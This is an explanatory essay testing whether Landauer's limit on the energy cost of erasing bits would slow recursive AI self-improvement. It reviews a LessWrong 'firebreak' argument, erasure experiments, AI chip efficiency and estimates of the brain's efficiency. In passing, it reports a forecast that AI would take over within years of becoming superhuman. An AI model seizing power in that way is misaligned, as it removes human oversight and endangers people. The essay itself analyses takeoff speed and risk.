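# Do the Laws of Physics Rule Out a Fast AI Takeoff? Landauer's Principle and Recursive Self-Improvement

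## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If this makes progress very fast and ever faster, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an explosion could happen and how long it would take. One argument comes from physics. Ordinary computers must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information they erase, and proponents argue that the best hardware will soon be close to that minimum. After that, they argue, an AI could become more capable only by acquiring more energy and more chips, which takes years.

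The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who stated the principle behind it in 1961. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The idea of an explosion dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He did not spell out that the process has to repeat, but Ord (2026) does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI builds a second, the second builds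 a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes. It can be seconds, when a system rewrites the program that wraps around it, or decades, when the improvement is a new kind of chip-making machine.

Good's passage contains no timetable. The reasoning holds whether the second machine follows the first by a day or by ten years, so most of the later argument has been about rates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with the same passage, describes the subject as "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a given amount of intelligence yields when it is used to improve itself. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. Ord uses the term even for cases where humans still do nearly all of the work, and for cases where the gains only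 speed up progress by some multiple or soon stop. In this broad sense it has already begun, since AI systems help to write the code for new AI systems and run some of the experiments.

### Speed, jumps and ceilings

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. A fast takeoff is often called "foom", which Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines as intelligence rising by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) within days or hours, for example from the capability of one human to that of human civilisation.

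Other writers measure takeoff by its effect on the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a gradual takeoff would involve growth several times faster than any the world economy has sustained.

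The argument from physics involves the speed of takeoff, discontinuities and ceilings, which are easy to confuse. A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier trend. A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of AI ability can rise a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it meets a ceiling. If ability doubles every year, it reaches the ceiling in about ten years, and if it doubles every week, it takes about ten weeks. The ceiling is the same in both cases, and neither path contains a discontinuity. If ability instead leaps 32-fold overnight, which is five years of progress at the yearly rate, and then goes back to doubling once a year, the path has a large discontinuity but still takes about another five years to reach the ceiling.

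People may expect a sudden takeoff for different reasons. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, distinguishes two of them. One is recursive self-improvement. The other is a capability threshold, where a machine becomes far more powerful once its last missing part is in place, as perhaps happened when humans evolved from apes. A threshold could produce a jump without self-improvement, while growth from self-improvement could be very rapid but still continuous.

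Ord similarly distinguishes ceilings from limits on speed. A ceiling on capability eventually flattens the curve. A cap on the amount of progress per year makes the curve a straight line, and a cap on the percentage growth rate makes it an exponential, which can keep rising. By itself, the Landauer limit is a ceiling because it sets the maximum number of erasures per joule of energy. The argument against fast takeoff therefore requires a further step from this ceiling to a conclusion about time.

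Headroom is how much a quantity could still improve before it reaches a stated limit. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives AI's headroom in orders of magnitude of effective compute, with separate estimates for software and chips.

### Landauer's limit as a firebreak

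The clearest statement of the argument is a July 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In it, the pseudonymous Noosphere89 revisited an essay Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). That essay sorted believers in a technological "singularity" into three schools. Accelerating Change held that technology feeds on itself and follows smooth, typically exponential curves. Event Horizon held that minds smarter than ours make the future unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school adopted Good's feedback loop, and its strong version compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. It held that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

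Noosphere89 (2022), in *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, judged that the other two schools had turned out most accurate and that the Intelligence Explosion school was "interestingly wrong". The reason was energy. In the comments under the post the author wrote that Landauer's limit "acts as a firebreak for fast-takeoff". A mildly superhuman AI could not make itself orders of magnitude more intelligent in minutes, hours or weeks, because it would first have to go out into the physical world and acquire more energy to run more computation. Pieced together from the post and the comments, the argument goes like this:

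1. More intelligence needs more computation, at a fixed rate of exchange between the two.
2. Computers stay irreversible. They go on discarding information as they work, and so go on paying the Landauer cost.
3. Hardware is close to the Landauer limit, so there is little more computation to get out of each joule.
4. Therefore more computation needs more energy, roughly in proportion.
5. The supply of energy and chips grows slowly.
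6. Therefore takeoff lasts years.

Noosphere89 based the link between intelligence and computation on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which he took to mean that computation matters more for intelligence than algorithms do. The comments add the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are measured relations between a language model's performance, its size and the amount of its training data. Noosphere89 also roughly estimated that a personal computer drawing 300 watts might eventually manage about ten times the computation of a human brain, and that this would be more or less the limit.

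The premise about irreversible computers gets more attention because the author saw reversible computing as the way around Landauer's limit. Noosphere89 took quantum computers to be the only known reversible machines. They would instead be subject to the Margolus–Levitin limit, which caps the operations per second that a given amount of energy can support. The author put the gap between the two limits at about 35 orders of magnitude, and granted that such machines would favour the Intelligence Explosion school. But Noosphere89 was pessimistic about quantum or reversible computers becoming practical before 2100, and accepted that the argument would fail if they did and companies could reliably train AI on them.

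The numbered list is longer than the author's own. Challenged in the comments about how much the argument took for granted, Noosphere89 named only two assumptions: everyone uses classical computers, and thermodynamics holds, so that the energy has to come from somewhere. The other premises are in the text all the same, and the conclusion does not follow without them. A formula makes this easier to see, though the post has none. Let A be the capability of an AI system and P the electrical power its computers use. Then

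A = a × f × P / (kT ln 2)

Here P / (kT ln 2) is the largest number of bits that irreversible computers could erase each second on power P, f is the fraction of this maximum that real hardware achieves, and a is the capability gained per erasure. A change in any of these terms can raise capability. The argument rules out the terms other than P one at a time. Its last premise is that neither P nor the stock of chips that use it can rise quickly.

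The next two sections cover the claim that f is already near its maximum. The first is about Landauer's principle and today's chips, and the second is about the human brain, which people often use as a yardstick for what hardware can do. The section on reversible, cold and quantum computers covers whether kT ln 2 has to stay fixed. The section on getting more from the same hardware covers whether a is fixed, which is a question about software, and the section on electricity, chips and factories covers growth in P. Another section covers the final inference, from a limited supply of energy to a takeoff lasting years, which depends on how quickly AI could improve while still below the ceiling.

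The post also claims that sudden jumps happen only at the start, when models, as they grow, go from failing at a task altogether to doing it passably. After that, on this view, progress is continuous, and one jump does not cause the next.

Noosphere89 still expected AI to take over within about several years of becoming superhuman, which might be too fast for the public to notice, and was moving towards an estimate of 30 to 60% for existential risk from AI this century. The firebreak would allow some time for alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend, and in particular time to learn from experiments instead of relying on theory alone. Noosphere89 also thought that with energy this scarce, nobody could build a superintelligence in a basement.

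### A strong form and a weak form

The claim that Landauer's principle rules out an intelligence explosion has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an explosion is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine, because it would require computers to erase more bits than the principle allows for their energy supply. In the weak form, an explosion breaks no physical law, but hardware near the limit slows it down because every further gain has to wait for new power stations and chip factories. The 2022 post argues for the weak form.

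The strong form of the argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published arguments all make weaker claims. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares today's investment in superintelligence to an imagined 1925 in which every car manufacturer promises a car that needs no fuel. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a car, and Lawrence, inspired partly by Landauer's principle, has been looking for an equivalent statement about intelligence. A footnote narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity". He does not claim to have found a proof, and says the mathematical work towards one is still far from complete.

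There is a theorem in the area, with a narrower conclusion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, asked when capability could become infinite in a finite time. They start from the power supply of a computing facility, subtract the losses from conversion and cooling, and divide by kT ln 2 to get the greatest possible number of erasures per second. Multiplying by the most capability that one erasure can add gives a number φ, which stays bounded as long as the power does. Their inequality is then

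dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ

where I is capability and Φ(I) describes how far capability speeds up its own improvement. If Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time. This excludes a singularity in the mathematical sense. It does not exclude exponential growth: with Φ(I) equal to I, the inequality allows capability to grow exponentially on a constant supply of power, at a rate set by φ. And if Φ grows sufficiently faster than I, the power cap alone no longer rules out the singularity.

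More writers hold the weak form. Arifette and Dabert, in a post written for a course at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, list the Landauer limit, the energy supply and the slow pace of hardware development among the factors that would slow self-improvement, and they expect progress to be closer to linear than explosive. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, another forum post, discusses the comparison with perpetual motion and looks in mathematics, computability and physics for a proof of impossibility, but finds none. It expects a slower takeoff, limited by the need to manufacture chips but still far faster than human research.

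*Bits per Joule* (2026), a post about the thermodynamics of learning, distinguishes inward from outward self-improvement. Inward improvement gets more out of the resources an AI already has, through better hardware or algorithms. Outward improvement acquires more resources. Thermodynamics limits inward improvement, measured in bits learned per joule, but the post explicitly allows for rapid gains before that limit is reached. Noosphere89's argument works only if inward improvement is already nearly exhausted, leaving only outward improvement.

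## What Landauer's principle forbids, and how far today's chips are from it

### From two states to one

A one-bit memory is any object with two stable states, labeled 0 and 1. Erasing the bit means resetting it to a fixed value, say 0, by a procedure that doesn't depend on the value it held before. Afterwards nobody can recover the old value from the memory. Landauer's limit follows from this definition and the second law of thermodynamics.

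Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, so the bit starts with an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset only one state is possible, and because ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero too. The memory has lost k ln 2. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. Therefore

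Q / T ≥ k ln 2, and so Q ≥ kT ln 2

A box containing a single gas molecule gives the same answer. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. Pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half erases the bit. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes at least kT ln 2 of work. For the gas to end at its starting temperature, all of that work must leave the box as heat.

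At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in moving through a potential difference of one volt.) One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Chips run hotter than the room, but even at 100 °C the minimum energy per erasure is only about a quarter higher.

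Computers erase information constantly, mostly in their logic gates. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 leaves three possible inputs, so the gate has discarded information, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy it must release as heat. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which discards nothing, so the principle sets no minimum for it. Reversible computing relies on operations of this kind.

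### Tests with beads, cantilevers and memory cells

Most physicists accepted the principle long before anyone could test it, largely because it solved an old puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a demon that opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. This heats one chamber and cools the other, and the temperature difference can drive an engine, apparently without the demon doing any work. Charles Bennett later showed that the demon's measurements need not use any energy, so the second law of thermodynamics holds only if clearing its memory does. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) recount in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* that this argument persuaded most physicists, but some critics inside and outside physics kept disputing it.

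The heat from a single erasure is too small to measure directly, so experimenters follow a microscopic particle and calculate how much heat it gave to its surroundings from its path and the forces on it. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues did this in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), using a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. They switched a laser beam back and forth between two points 10,000 times a second, which acted on the bead as two wells with a barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power the barrier was more than 8 kT high, so the bead would cross it by chance only about once every 3,000 seconds.

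To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second, moved the sample so that the flowing water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. As they slowed the erasure, this average approached kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

The weak point was reliability. The bead ended up in the intended well at most about 95% of the time, and an erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum. For a procedure that succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

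kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is only 0.19 kT at 80% success. To get round this, Bérut and colleagues in their longer account averaged only over the runs that ended in the right well. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, those runs gave 0.72 kT, against a theoretical 0.69.

Jun and his colleagues did not need this correction. Every 10 milliseconds, they photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, computed the force it would feel at that spot in a double well, and applied that force with electrodes. Since the wells existed only in the computer, the experimenters could give them any shape, and they chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough for complete erasure. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the wells, so the particle could end up in either. This took only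 0.05 kT, which indicates that the work in the main experiment was needed to merge two states into one, not just to move the particle.

In both experiments, some individual erasures released less heat than the limit because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the particle the right way, but the average never fell below the limit. Other groups have since tested the principle with nanomagnets, electrical circuits and single atoms. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical counterpart of the control, in which experimenters moved charge across a resistor without erasing anything and lost far less energy than kT ln 2, as the theory predicts.

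The most recent test replaces the particle with a tiny vibrating beam. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a cantilever that swings about 1,090 times a second and created the two wells with an electric force. The Lyon group had already come within 1% of the limit with slow erasures, lasting around a fifth of a second, and Barros and colleagues studied fast ones. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find fast erasures that need little work, then tested them on the real device. For an erasure lasting a single swing, the learned procedure needed about a quarter of the work of the simple one. At speeds where the simple procedure broke down, the learned one failed between once in a hundred and once in a thousand attempts.

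### The price of speed

The limit applies to an infinitely slow erasure. A faster erasure uses more energy, for much the same reason that pulling a spoon through honey quickly takes more effort. The drag on the particle is proportional to its speed, which is the distance divided by the time. The energy lost is the drag times the distance, so the extra energy is proportional to the distance squared divided by the time.

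Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, turned this into exact bounds. If W is the least work with which anyone could erase a bit in time τ, then

ln 2 + Var(x) / (2Dτ) ≤ W / kT ≤ ln 2 + 2 Var(x) / (Dτ)

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, which grows with the square of the distance between the wells, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. Halving the time doubles the extra energy required. Making the device ten times smaller cuts it a hundredfold, if D stays the same. Proesmans and colleagues calculated that earlier experiments had used between three and six times the minimum extra energy.

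The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly depends heavily on the device. For the glass bead, it was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so an erasure lasting 20 seconds used about 1.1 kT in total. The cantilever, with the simple procedure, used the same total but took only about 10 milliseconds. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) studied a bit that consists of the presence or absence of a single particle. Their results suggest that the shortest timescale for erasing it is ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature that is about 25 femtoseconds (25 millionths of a nanosecond), or roughly 1/20,000 of a modern AI chip's clock cycle.

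*Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that fast practical computing uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. But in a small enough device with little friction, gigahertz speeds alone would require far less energy than chips now use.

Ordinary circuits also waste some heat no matter how slowly they run. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, studied a DRAM cell, the kind used in most computers' main memory. It stores a bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor, and theirs was small enough for them to count individual electrons. When they erased it at 300 K, it always released more heat than Landauer's limit, even though they gave every step that mattered as long as it needed.

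The shape of the energy landscape explains this. A bead can rest in either of two wells, but a capacitor connected to its supply line has only one resting charge. A stored 0 or 1 is like a ball held partway up the side of a single bowl, with the transistor keeping it there. Erasure begins by letting the ball roll down, and that energy is lost however long one waits. More reliable storage requires holding the ball higher, which increases the loss. Putting Shimizu and colleagues' measured values into their own formula gives about 4.3 kT for the erasure they describe in most detail, roughly six times the Landauer limit. They expect the same obstacle to be widespread because most electronics consists of transistors and capacitors. Still, a factor of six is tiny compared with the gap between real chips and the limit.

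### What the principle leaves open

Landauer's principle does not limit how much a computer can achieve with each erasure, because it does not restrict which program the computer runs. For example, a program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million by doing a million additions, or by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result. On the same chip, both methods use the same energy per erased bit, but the second needs several hundred thousand times fewer operations.

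For the same reason, Landauer's principle sets no maximum on intelligence. Deriving one would require knowing the smallest number of erasures that a given level of intelligence needs, and thermodynamics does not provide that number. It would have to come from a theory of intelligence, or at least from measurements of how much computation the best possible software needs.

Landauer's principle limits how fast a finished machine can run on a given power supply, but it doesn't limit how quickly designers, human or artificial, can come up with a better one.

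A self-improving AI would not have to violate Landauer's principle at any stage, so the comparison with perpetual motion fails. A perpetual motion machine must violate the second law from the moment it starts. A self-improving AI is more like a car industry that keeps improving fuel efficiency up to some maximum. Landauer's principle sets the corresponding maximum for computing hardware, and the room for improvement depends on how far below it the hardware is now.

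### From erasures to arithmetic

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The natural measure of a chip's efficiency is FLOP per joule. Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires deciding how many bits an operation erases.

Forethought made this conversion in March 2025, in what it called a rough research note. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so 16 bits become 8 and at least 8 are erased. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps, Forethought rounded the total to 10 erasures per FLOP. Dividing about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought put the chips of the time at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is below the limit by a factor of three million, or 6.5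 orders of magnitude.

The figure of 10 is too low for an ordinary multiplier, because it counts only the information lost between the inputs and the final output. An ordinary multiplier consists of many gates, and nearly all of them discard information along the way. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, estimates that a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which around 30 switch in a typical operation. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit one would switch about 120. If each switch counts as one erasure, the limit falls to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, and the gap between today's chips and the limit shrinks to 5.5 orders of magnitude. To do better, the circuit would have to avoid discarding its intermediate results, which would make it partly reversible.

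Some estimates use much larger conversion factors. A commenter on the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* tried to make sense of the claim that hardware was only three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit. The commenter's example was a games console that draws 200 watts and performs 10¹³ FLOP per second. At the limit, the same power would allow nearly 10²³ erasures per second, ten orders of magnitude more than the console's operations. To reduce that gap to three orders, the commenter had to attribute one to inefficiency and six to the conversion, which implies a million erasures per operation. The commenter doubted that figure, with good reason, because it is thousands of times the number of switches in a bare multiplier.

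The claim about three orders of magnitude probably comes from applying estimates for a single switch to a whole computer. In their 2012 article, Bérut and colleagues wrote that a logic operation in silicon used about 1,000 times the Landauer limit and was forecast to reach the limit within a couple of decades. Jun and colleagues gave a similar figure of about 1,000 kT for the lowest switching energies at the time. Both figures describe a single switch at its best. A chip needs many switches for one multiplication, and it also uses energy to move the numbers to and from the circuit that multiplies them.

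### AI chips in 2026

Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule was a round number from early 2025 and is worth checking against newer chips. The result depends heavily on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. A chip can do many more 4-bit operations per joule than 16-bit ones, and manufacturers tend to advertise the 4-bit figure.

Nvidia launched its Rubin processor in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, each one performs 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision when training a model, and 50 × 10¹⁵ when running a finished one. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes the lower figure as the dense rate, meaning the rate without skipping any multiplications. At 16 bits the rate is only 4 × 10¹⁵, according to a table from the hardware site Wccftech. The best available figure for power consumption is 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, from AgentWiki,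 a less reliable source. If that figure is wrong by a factor of two, the result would shift by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

For older chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for Nvidia's H100 and 2.1 × 10¹² for Meta's MTIA, both at 16 bits. The last column of the table applies Forethought's rule, using 5 erasures for a 4-bit operation, 10 for an 8-bit operation and 20 for a 16-bit operation.

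| Chip | Precision | FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7.1 |
| Meta MTIA | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 6.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 6.9–7.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit, assuming half the 4-bit rate | 0.8–1.0 × 10¹³ | 6.6–6.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 6.6–6.7 |

These are peak rates for the processor alone. Real workloads rarely keep a chip fully busy, and a data centre also needs power for networking and cooling, so the actual gap is somewhat larger. Forethought's estimate has held up. In 2026 the best chips are still between six and seven orders of magnitude short of the limit using Forethought's conversion, and between five and six if every switch in the multiplier is counted. With 10 erasures per operation, f in the previous section's formula, the fraction of possible erasures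 that real hardware achieves, is about one in 3.5 million.

Ho and his co-authors cite estimates that computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI finds that efficiency grows about 40% a year, doubling every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gives that rate in 2026. At that rate, covering 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 45 years. But that is the pace of an industry run by people, and Landauer's principle doesn't limit AIs that design chips to the same pace.

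Most of the latest progress has come from using shorter numbers. In the table, Rubin does at most 60% more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the H100, which is several years older. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4 and 8 bits, but only about 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice before reaching a single bit, so this source of efficiency will run out soon even if AI models tolerate ever coarser arithmetic.

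### Why ordinary transistors stop much sooner

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology. A CMOS circuit represents one value of a bit by charging a transistor and the wire attached to it, and the other by draining that charge, which turns nearly all of the stored energy into heat. Charging and draining a wire once takes energy CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage.

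Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to charge a given length of wire. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire on a chip has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, and industry forecasts show no decline over the next 15 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and draining that much wire takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is some 8,000 times the Landauer limit, not counting the energy used by the transistor itself.

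Longer journeys cost much more. The paper collects typical energies for modern processors, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 fJ | about 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ | about 200 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 fJ | about 1.7 billion |

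Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Designers fetch less often by using each number many times once it is on the chip, but they cannot avoid fetching entirely.

Lowering the voltage would save energy, but leakage limits how far it can fall. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it by a factor of about 50. But a transistor never shuts off completely, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current through it by a factor of ten. In theory a circuit could work at 36 millivolts, but its transistors would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Some studies find that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because they slow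 down at lower voltages and leak for longer during each operation. Others put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

Leakage wastes much less power than it used to. With an older type of transistor, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of its power budget. Newer transistors raise the channel into a fin, which lets the gate control it from several sides and cuts the leakage to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage now matters mainly because it stops designers from lowering the voltage further.

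Ho and his co-authors combined these constraints into an estimate of the best that CMOS could ever do. Their model adds up two costs for each operation:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, N is the number of transistors that switch, and each switch also charges one wire of length L with capacitance c per unit length. They left out leakage because it was negligible in most cases. They chose a range for each quantity, from what looks achievable on present trends to what might just be possible. The switching energy, for example, runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, partly because random thermal noise would easily disrupt a transistor that switched with the minimum energy. The number of switches runs from 30 to 3,000, and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these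 ranges many times and looked at the spread of results.

The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. Assuming energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of 200. Ho and his co-authors interpret the central estimate as a 50% chance that progress stops before reaching it. The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, and in a summary of the paper they estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

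The room for improvement has barely shrunk on the 2026 figures. Rubin's energy efficiency could still rise by a factor of 130 to 170 at 16 bits, and of 240 to 310 at 4 bits. The two ranges differ because a 4-bit operation on Rubin takes about a ninth as much energy as a 16-bit one, whereas in the model it takes a sixteenth.

The estimate applies only to chips like today's, whose digital circuits store information as electric charge, discard it as they go, and keep memory separate from logic. It doesn't cover carbon nanotubes, optical connections or processing inside memory. Forethought uses the CMOS figure for improvement within the current technology and attributes the other four or so orders of magnitude to technologies that might replace it. Whether any irreversible technology could get that far is disputed. Jacob Cannell, for example, argues in work mainly about the brain that wires and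 the need for reliability make the limit much tighter.

Noosphere89's premise that hardware is close to the Landauer limit is therefore wrong by several orders of magnitude. There is better support for the more modest claim that CMOS chips can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient, and that further progress would require a different kind of hardware. At 40% a year, the industry would reach that limit in about 16 years. But the limit applies only to CMOS, and no law of thermodynamics prevents replacing it. A 200-fold improvement would also matter. Ho and his co-authors calculate in their summary that with CMOS chips at their limit, a year of the world's energy consumption would power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, or around ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

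A more ordinary example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision. On chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it takes 10¹³ joules, or about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. By the same rule of squares, the CMOS limit at 8 bits is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, which would reduce the run's energy use to about 24 megawatt-hours. At Forethought's Landauer limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the run would take 0.9 kilowatt-hours, about enough to bring ten litres of cold water to the boil. The original 2.8 gigawatt-hours could power a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP on the best possible CMOS chips, or 3 × 10³² FLOP at the Landauer limit.

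## Whether the human brain already computes near the physical limit

Noosphere89 expected that a 300-watt personal computer would eventually perform at most about ten times as much computation as a human brain, which is 30 watts per brain's worth of computation. A real brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so the estimate assumes that the brain is already about as close to the physical limit as any machine will get.

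Jacob Cannell explains in *Brain Efficiency* why the brain's distance from the practical limit matters for takeoff. If the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the limit, hardware that matches the brain could still improve a millionfold. Cannell equates this with about two decades of ordinary progress, which an intelligence explosion might compress into a much shorter time. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve through a fast takeoff. Cannell believes the brain is near the limit, while Yudkowsky believes it is very far from it.

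### Yudkowsky's half-million

Yudkowsky gave his figure in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay in dialogue form that argues against forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel of living cells, which is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He wrote that this leaves the brain short of the thermodynamic limit at its temperature by a factor of about half a million. He used this mainly to argue that if evolution left the brain's hardware so inefficient, its much younger software for general intelligence is unlikely to be anywhere near optimal.

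The essay gives no calculation for the number, but it is easy to reconstruct one. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A synaptic operation is one signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Each operation takes 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 electronvolts. Dividing that by Yudkowsky's figure of half a million gives 1.2 electronvolts, enough to erase about 70 bits at the Landauer limit. An 8-bit multiplication erases about 10 bits if only the lost inputs count, and about 120 if every switch in the multiplier counts. So Yudkowsky's figure is about right if a synaptic operation is worth roughly one 8-bit multiplication and each erasure takes only kT ln 2 of energy.

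The number of operations is much less certain than the wattage. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, defends 10¹³ a second, which would make the gap ten times larger. NIST, the US standards institute, says the brain performs 10¹⁸ mathematical operations a second on 20 watts. At that rate, the gap to the same 1.2 electronvolts would shrink to a factor of about a hundred.

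In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell quoted Yudkowsky's passage and called him "completely out of his depth". Cannell wrote that synapses do far more than flip a switch, and that wires use most of the energy anyway. A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, and the argument soon spread over several long threads, mostly about bits, wires and synapses.

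### The energy of a reliable bit

A stored bit is safe only if random thermal motion rarely pushes it into the wrong state. If E is the height of the energy barrier between the two states, the chance of an error each time the device switches is roughly

exp(−E / kT)

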